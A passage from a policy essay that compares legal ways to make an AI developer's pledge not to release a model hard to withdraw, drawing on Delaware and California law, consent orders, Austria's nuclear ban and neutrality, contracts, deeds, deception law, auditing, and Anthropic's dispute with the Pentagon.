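Delaware's procedure for amending its constitution is the closest American match to Austria's. Delaware is the only state whose legislature can amend the constitution without voters' approval. Two thirds of the members of each chamber must pass the amendment, and the next legislature must pass it again by the same majorities after a general election.

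Repealing a pledge written into that constitution would require the same steps. Rivals would have months of warning, and voters could replace the legislators before the second vote. But adopting the pledge would take just as long, so a developer that wanted to reassure its rivals this year would have to rely on something weaker.

In California, citizens can put a statute on the ballot by collecting enough signatures (546,651 for the 2026 election), and a simple majority of voters can pass it. The legislature cannot amend or repeal such a statute without voters' approval, unless the statute allows it.

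California's courts enforce this rule. Proposition 103, an insurance measure that voters passed in 1988, lets legislators amend it only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes. In 1990 the legislature exempted one type of insurance from its price controls. The state's Supreme Court struck the exemption down in 1995 because it did not further those purposes.

Companies have used California's ballot initiative process to write rules for themselves. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent more than $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, which classifies their drivers as independent contractors. Legislators can amend it only by a seven-eighths majority in each chamber, so eleven members of the Assembly or six senators can block a change. An AI developer could sponsor an initiative that made its pledge law and set the same threshold for amending it.

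But Uber and Lyft wanted protection from legislators, whereas a developer's pledge mainly needs protection from the developer. A simple majority of voters can repeal any initiative. A company that could afford a campaign to adopt its pledge could also afford one to repeal it, and winning would let it release a valuable product. The repeal campaign would at least be public and slow, and the company could lose.

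California's constitution also bars ballot measures that name or identify a private corporation to perform a function or have a power or duty. So an initiative could not order OpenAI alone to keep its promise, and would have to cover a class of developers, including some that had promised nothing.

A *consent order* requires no legislation. A company accused of breaking the law agrees to restrictions, and an agency or court makes them binding without a trial. In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications. Its laboratories had invented the transistor and later developed the Unix operating system, but the settlement kept this large, profitable company out of the growing computer market for more than twenty-five years. In the 1980s a new settlement lifted the restriction in return for the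 break-up of AT&T's telephone network.

Courts are reluctant to release a company from an order like this. Since 1992, the Supreme Court's test for changing many court-approved settlements has required a significant change in facts or law, and a party that foresaw the change when it signed will usually fail. A developer would struggle to argue that a rival had caught up unexpectedly, because that possibility is obvious from the start. But if the government agrees to lift the order, the judge is much more likely to approve.

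Agency orders are less secure. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, finalized an order that barred the AI company Rytr from selling a service for generating customer reviews. FTC orders usually last twenty years, but a year later, under new leadership, the agency set this one aside because it concluded that its original complaint did not show a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

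Another difficulty is that an agency needs a plausible accusation before it can settle one, so a developer that has done nothing wrong cannot volunteer for an order. It could not copy OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general either.

| Lock | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Californian statute | A majority of both chambers and the governor |
| Californian initiative | A majority of voters, or legislators as far as the initiative allows |
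| Delaware's constitution | Two thirds of the members of both chambers, before and after an election |
| Court-approved consent order | A judge, usually after a significant change or at both parties' request |
| FTC order | The commissioners |

An ordinary federal statute could override the first three. Passing one takes a simple majority in each chamber of Congress, the president's signature and, usually, 60 Senate votes to end debate, yet it could undo a pledge that two successive Delaware legislatures had to approve. A statute could not override an amendment to the federal constitution, but an amendment needs two thirds of both chambers and the approval of 38 states.

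### The Austrian power station that never ran

Austria's ban on nuclear power resembles a non-deployment pledge more closely than its neutrality does. Publicly owned electricity companies began building a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. They spent about 5.2 billion schillings on it, roughly €1.4 billion in today's money, and planned two more. By 1978 the 692-megawatt plant was ready to start.

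By then the chancellor was Bruno Kreisky, who had reassured West Germany about neutrality as a junior minister in 1954. After large protests, his government held a referendum on 5 November 1978 on a law permitting the plant to operate. Voters rejected it by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709 (50.47% to 49.53%), on a turnout of 64%. A switch of 15,035 votes would have allowed the plant to open. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave the opposition's supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office and won a larger majority the following year.

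In December parliament unanimously prohibited the use of nuclear fission to supply Austria with energy. The law barred anyone from building a new plant or starting an existing one. It was an ordinary statute, so parliament could legally have repealed it by simple majority.

People tried for years to reverse the decision, and the owners kept the plant in working order. In 1980 a petition to lift the ban gathered 421,282 signatures, almost three times as many as a rival petition to keep the plant closed. In March 1985 a last attempt in parliament fell short of the two-thirds majority that the parties treated as necessary, although the statute did not require one. The owners then began to liquidate the plant. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, hardly anyone campaigned to open it.

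Austria's nuclear plant at Zwentendorf has never produced power. In 1999 parliament gave the ban on nuclear power constitutional rank, in a law that also prohibits nuclear weapons on Austrian territory. Repealing that law would take the same two-thirds vote under Article 44 of the constitution as repealing neutrality.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants a developer to hold back a finished product. The ban held even though the plant was complete, its owners wanted to run it and nearly half the voters agreed with them. The prohibition was also exact. Austrian governments could reinterpret neutrality to fit membership of the UN and the EU, but they could not plausibly have denied that a reactor was running.

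Austria's ban on nuclear power is much weaker evidence for constitutional entrenchment, because the ban entered the constitution twenty-one years after the referendum, when the dispute was over. When a repeal might have succeeded, the ban was still an ordinary law. The referendum protected it because politicians did not want to overrule the voters without a two-thirds majority. That requirement was political, and it seems to have mattered more in 1985 than the legal one has since 1999. A developer could seek similar protection by having many outsiders vote on its pledge, even if the vote had no legal force. But few companies could hold a vote that the public cared about as much.

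Liquidating the plant added a physical obstacle. Until 1985 the owners would have had a reactor nearly ready to use if the law were repealed, but after that they would have had to replace missing parts first. A developer could create a similar obstacle by deleting a model's weights, but it would weaken as training an equally capable model became cheaper.

The ban also had drawbacks. The authorities built a power station nearby, at Dürnrohr, that burned coal until 2019, and Austria continued to import electricity from neighbours that had reactors. A developer's pledge has the same limits, since the developer's customers may turn to a more harmful product or buy the forbidden one from somebody else.

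### What the developer gives up

The simplest law would name the developer and repeat its pledge. California's constitution invalidates a special statute where a general one could apply, so a law for a single company would invite a challenge there. The federal constitution bars Congress and the states from punishing a named person by statute without a trial, but it allows some laws about one person or company. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that took control of former president Nixon's papers, reasoning that he was "a legitimate class of one". A law that adopts a company's promise at the company's request hardly looks like punishment, although a later board might argue that it had become punishment.

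In 2024 Congress passed a law that named a company, requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. President Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it, although it was still law, and he extended that instruction until a sale went through a year later. A developer that relied on a federal statute to make its pledge believable would need rivals to trust future legislatures not to repeal the statute and future presidents to enforce it.

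A general law avoids the problem of naming one company. Austria's nuclear ban was general in form, though only one plant existed. A rule against releasing a defined kind of model would similarly apply to any developer that had one, whether or not it had made a promise. Unlike a unilateral pledge, the rule would also prevent a rival subject to it from profiting by releasing alone. That risk was the main weakness of the pledge in the earlier example.

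But such a rule is ordinary regulation, and it needs a majority of legislators who think every developer should hold back. A developer that could persuade them would hardly need its own pledge. It would want the Austrian model mainly if legislators refused to restrict its competitors, or if those competitors were abroad.

A legislature could also pass a general law that developers could opt into. Any developer could register a pledge, and could then weaken it only after a year's notice or with a court's permission. California could come close to this by changing one sentence of SB 53 so that a weaker framework takes effect a year after it is published, instead of up to 30 days before.

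That change would probably make frameworks emptier. SB 53 requires developers to cover certain subjects but mostly lets them decide how strict to be. If every promise in a framework became hard to withdraw, lawyers would advise developers to include as few as possible. Anthropic's separate documents show how easily a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one that binds it. A register for individual pledges would have less of this problem, because a developer would register a pledge only if it wanted others to believe it, but the register might stay nearly empty.

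All these laws also give politicians, rather than the developer's owners, the power to free a developer from its pledge. Austria's parliament kept that power for itself, but a developer would hand it to people who never shared its reasons for promising. They might keep a mistaken pledge in force because no one wants to vote to release a dangerous machine, or lift a sound one because a large employer threatened to leave the state.

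Governments also buy AI models. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a developer. If the Pentagon signed a contract for a model on terms that the developer's framework ruled out, California could not enforce the framework against the developer.

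## Who could hold a developer to its pledge

Even if a charter or statute protects a pledge well, somebody has to notice a breach, have the right to object and want to use that right. When Austria sent its neutrality law to other governments in 1955, it gave them grounds to object if it later broke that pledge, though lawyers still disagree about how strong those grounds are.

### What Austria owes the states it notified

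Verdross thought the neutrality law by itself created no duty to other states. In his view, the duty arose from the notes, because each one was a promise that the receiving government accepted by recognising Austria's neutrality or by not objecting. He concluded that the promise had the same force as a treaty obligation, and that Austria could change it only under the conditions that apply to treaties. Toncic-Sorinj and the lawyer Felix Ermacora held that neutrality rested only on the Austrian law, so Austria could change it on its own.

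On Verdross's reading, neutrality resembles a contract with every state that accepted it. The Austrian diplomat Franz Cede objected that the notes had asked governments to recognise a status Austria had already adopted, not to accept an offer. Müller (2023), in *Neutrality in the Russia-Ukraine War*, finds that most lawyers now seem to agree with Cede. On their view, Austria made a unilateral declaration, which became binding once Austria had informed the other states and shown that it meant to be bound.

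In the 1950s many lawyers doubted that a state could bind itself by a unilateral declaration. Josef Kunz wrote in 1956 that Iceland's 1918 declaration of permanent neutrality was only a statement of policy with no international effect. The leading case on the question, Nuclear Tests, was decided in 1974.

Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. In June 1974 its embassy told New Zealand that the coming tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last of their type. In July the French president told a press conference that this round would be the last, and in October the defence minister agreed that he had left out the "normal course of events" qualification.

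Australia's attorney-general did not think France's statements amounted to a commitment. He told the Australian Senate that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. But the International Court of Justice (1974) held that France had bound itself. It said that a state that makes a public declaration "with an intent to be bound" has a legal duty to keep it, even if no other state accepts it, replies or gives anything in return. The court based this duty on good faith, and said that other states may rely on such a declaration and require the state to respect it. It then dismissed the case by nine votes to six, because France's commitment had already given Australia what it sought.

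France has never tested in the atmosphere again. But the court had also said that judges should interpret promises of this kind narrowly. When France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case and lost, because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, turned this case law into ten principles. Someone with authority to bind the state has to make the declaration, in clear and specific terms. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority automatically. The state may not revoke its declaration arbitrarily, and the commission lists three things to consider in judging whether a revocation is arbitrary:

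- what the declaration itself provides about revocation
- how far those to whom the state owes the duty have relied on it
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed

Austria's law promises permanent neutrality and has no provision for revoking it, which suggests that Austria could not easily withdraw. The end of the Cold War and Austria's entry into the EU make withdrawal easier to justify. It is harder to judge how far other states relied on the pledge. The Soviet Union gave up its position in Austria partly in return for neutrality, but it withdrew its troops before Austria notified other states of the law, and it no longer exists.

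### Whether Austria could leave by sending a letter

Tichy maintains that Austria may end its neutrality unilaterally. When Müller asked him in 2023 about the lawyer Peter Hilpold's view that other states could object, Tichy replied that objections would be irrelevant. Bußjäger agrees in *Neutrality, NATO and the Demos* that Austria can act alone. He argues that other states watched Austria reduce its neutrality over decades without protesting, so Austria can now end it completely by notifying them and does not need their formal acceptance.

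If Bußjäger is right, people who overlook small departures from a promise may lose their say over the whole of it, which should worry anyone who relies on one. The argument is open to challenge, because a state that tolerated Austria's part in EU sanctions did not obviously agree that Austria could join NATO, and Tichy, as the foreign ministry's own lawyer, had a professional interest in keeping Austria's options open. But Russia, the state most likely to object, has conceded the point. One of its deputy foreign ministers said in 1995 that the future of Austrian neutrality was for Austria to decide.

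Lawyers generally accept that a permanently neutral state may end its neutrality, but not during a war or just before one. Müller concluded that Austria could not properly give up its neutrality while the war in Ukraine continued. A similar rule for developers would stop them from withdrawing a pledge during a race. That would make the pledge far more useful to rivals, but it would also keep a mistaken pledge in force when it did the most damage.

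Other states have had chances to complain about Austria's conduct. Müller argues that Austria breached international neutrality law in three ways when responding to the war in Ukraine, by letting weapons for Ukraine cross its territory, helping to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves, and joining the arms embargo against Russia. Tichy argues that these were not breaches because other states knew what Austria's EU membership involved and accepted it. Müller replies that a state cannot reduce its duties to others by amending its own constitution.

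The International Court of Justice could settle this. Austria is one of a small group of states that accept its jurisdiction without restriction, according to Tichy's *Die Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit der österreichischen Verfassung aus der Sicht der Verwaltung* (2023). But only a state that has also accepted the court's general jurisdiction can sue Austria on this basis. Britain is the only one of the four former occupying powers that still accepts it, although Russia has the strongest grievance. No state has brought a case in seventy years, and Müller thinks one very unlikely because other states take so little interest in Austrian neutrality.

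So Austria's promisees have had rights of uncertain strength and little wish to use them. A developer would want promisees with more to lose.

### Why a company needs another route

A company cannot bind itself as France did. The commission's principles cover only states, and only states can be parties to cases before the International Court. The host state could itself declare, for example, that it will not let any of its companies release a certain kind of model, but the state, not the company, would be making that promise and could withdraw it.

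National law makes it harder to bind oneself by a promise alone. English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise, however seriously meant, unless the other side gave something in return. Pennsylvania is an exception. Under a 1927 statute, a signed written promise does not fail because nothing was given in return if the signer also states an intention to be legally bound, which is close to the rule in the French case. Elsewhere, a developer that wants to be bound has four main substitutes for a bare promise.

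| Route | Who can sue | Usual remedy | Can the developer withdraw for the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, and sometimes outsiders it was meant to benefit | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Only by agreement or as the contract allows |
| Reliance on a promise | Someone who reasonably acted on it and lost by doing so | Often compensation for that loss | Usually, by giving clear notice |
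| English deed | The people the deed is made out to | Damages, seldom an injunction | Only if the deed allows it or they release the developer |
| Federal deception law | The Federal Trade Commission | An order to stop | Yes, if it does so openly |

### Contracts and open offers

A developer could make its promise a contract by selling it, and courts rarely ask whether the price was fair. A university could pay a dollar for a promise not to release a certain model for two years. But if the developer broke the promise, the university would recover only what it had lost, which is close to nothing. The contract could set a larger sum in advance, but American courts would enforce it only if it were a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The developer would therefore pay little for breaking its promise, even if doing so greatly harmed the public.

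An injunction is more useful, because a judge can forbid the release. English courts have long readily granted injunctions against people who promised *not* to do something. American judges have more discretion and consider the hardship to each side and the public interest, so a developer could argue that the public needs its model.

The two parties can also cancel their contract, though outsiders can sometimes prevent this. Under an English statute of 1999, if a contract gives an outsider a right and the outsider has told the party that made the promise that it agrees, the two parties normally cannot remove the right without the outsider's consent. American law has a similar rule. A developer could name fifty hospitals, insurers and universities as beneficiaries and ask each to agree in writing. Unlike replies to a press release, their written agreement would normally prevent the two parties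 from removing their rights without their consent.

A company can also make an offer to the whole world. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank. Louisa Carlill used the product, caught influenza and sued. In 1892 the Court of Appeal held that she had accepted the offer by doing what the advertisement asked, and that the deposit showed the company meant its promise.

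A developer could offer \$500 million to any rival that holds back its own model for a year, payable if the developer releases first. A rival would accept by holding back. It would be well placed to hold the developer to its pledge, since it would have given up revenue and would be watching closely. However, a competition authority might treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market. The developer could also withdraw the offer before any rival had begun holding back, though American law generally protects a rival that has already started.

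### Promises that people relied on

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the person who made it got nothing in return. The person suing has to show that whoever made the promise should have expected people to act on it, that they did, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. Delaware requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. English courts generally accept this argument as a defence but not as grounds for a claim.

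Ypsilanti Township in Michigan sued to hold General Motors to an alleged promise. The township had granted the company tax reductions for its Willow Run factory, and company officials had spoken of keeping production and jobs there. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a local judge ordered it to stay. An appeals court reversed the order in August 1993. It held that the officials had only expressed hopes, as companies seeking tax reductions commonly do, and had not made a promise.

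People who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause would face the same difficulty. The policy's wording was firmer than anything General Motors had offered, but Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it, and a court could find that nobody should have relied on it staying the same. Even if they won, the court would probably award them money for what they had given up, such as a better-paid job elsewhere, and would be very unlikely to order a pause. A developer can also defeat most claims based on later reliance by clearly announcing a change.

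### Deeds

The nearest thing in English law to Austria's declaration is a deed, a formal document that binds its maker even if nobody gives anything in return. The document must make clear that it is a deed, and either two authorised officers or one director in front of a witness can sign it for a company. One party can make a deed alone, as a *deed poll*, in favour of people it names or describes. Bidders in Australian takeovers routinely sign deed polls that let the target's shareholders enforce the promise to pay them.

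A deed is irrevocable once made, unless it reserves a power to revoke. A developer could reserve that power for conditions like the commission's, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, and let an arbitrator decide whether they had arisen. Beneficiaries have twelve years to sue for a breach, twice as long as under an ordinary English contract.

The remedy is again the weak point. English courts usually refuse injunctions to people who gave nothing in return for a promise, and a charity that lost nothing would win only token damages. The developer can fix this by charging each beneficiary a small sum, which makes the deed a contract as well. Most American states no longer let a formal seal take the place of payment, so American companies could sign a deed under English law or use a British subsidiary that holds the model.

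A deed in favour of many beneficiaries would be hard to undo, even if it proved mistaken, because the developer would need a release from each of them. The arbitrator would therefore matter as much as the beneficiaries.

### Deception law

The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It could pursue a developer that advertised a pledge it was secretly breaking or never meant to keep. Consumers cannot sue under the same statute. The FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and can then seek more than \$50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook paid \$5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. But in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts.

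Deception law punishes false statements, and a developer that openly drops its pledge is no longer making one. The FTC has, however, limited companies' freedom to drop promises about data already collected. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, with renting out customers' personal data after promising not to. The company had also changed its policy and applied the change to data it already held. The FTC treated this as unfair because customers had handed over their data under the old promise. By analogy, a developer that promised never to train on customers' conversations could not safely drop the promise for old conversations. A pledge not to release a future model does not cover anything customers have already handed over.

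States have their own deception laws. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that these could count as commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading, and Nike settled the following year for \$1.5 million. In 2004 Californian voters limited suits like Kasky's to people who had lost money or property.

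Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, investors could sue over false statements about its safety practices. But they normally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If breaking a pledge made the company richer, its shares might rise, and the investors would have no loss to claim.

### Noticing a breach

None of these rights helps people who do not know that the developer has broken its promise. Austria's bans on joining military alliances and hosting foreign bases are easy to monitor, because an alliance deters enemies only if they know about it, and people living near a base would see its soldiers and fences. The vaguer parts of neutrality are harder to check. For example, a weapons shipment can cross the country by rail without most people noticing.

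A developer's conduct ranges just as widely.

| What the pledge forbids | Who would know of a breach |
|---|---|
| Selling a model to the public | Everyone, on the same day |
| Giving one customer private access | The customer and some staff |
| Using the model for the company's own research | Staff |
| Training the model | Staff; outsiders may see a busy data centre but not what it is computing |

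Suppose a developer would gain $b$ from a breach, outsiders would discover it with probability $d$, and it would then lose $F$. A self-interested developer keeps the pledge only if

$$dF \geq b, \quad \text{that is, if } F \geq \frac{b}{d}.$$

If a developer would gain \$1 billion by breaking its pledge and has a 25% chance of being caught, the loss it faces if caught must be at least \$4 billion to deter it. If inspections raise the chance to 80%, \$1.25 billion is enough. Courts that award only provable losses will seldom award either amount, so a promisee may gain more from better inspection than from a better right to sue.

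Employees are the most likely source of information about internal use. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they report serious dangers. The law also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see these summaries.

Outside auditors could see more. On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

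The companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor with good access could tell whether a company was using a forbidden model internally, which no customer or rival can. But the company would have to include the pledge in the audit and leave the auditor free to tell the promisees what it found. The accord also gives the promisees no right to sue. A developer could write the missing terms into a deed, including duties to admit a named auditor and to publish the auditor's finding on the pledge.

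### When the host state punishes the pledge

The American government has already shown that it can penalise a developer for a promise of restraint. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

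Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The company requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

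The majority in the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for any pledge about how customers use a model, because the developer needs some control after delivery to enforce it, and the government can treat that control as a security risk. A developer that gives up that control avoids the accusation but can no longer enforce the pledge.

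Anthropic's refusal to drop these limits is better evidence of its intentions than a published policy, because a company that cared little about them would probably have given way. The refusal may also discourage other developers from making similar promises. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including Google.

Austria had no government above it that could punish its neutrality, and the foreign powers best able to punish it had either asked for the promise or recognised it within weeks. Under the International Law Commission's principles, a state that clearly accepts another's declaration may take on duties of its own in relation to it. A developer could ask its host state for something similar, such as a clause in every government contract that acknowledges the pledge and rules out penalties for keeping it. The Pentagon refused Anthropic a much narrower concession. A pledge to withhold a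 model from everyone at least does not require the developer to control a customer's copy, but a government that wanted the model could still move its other business to a competitor.
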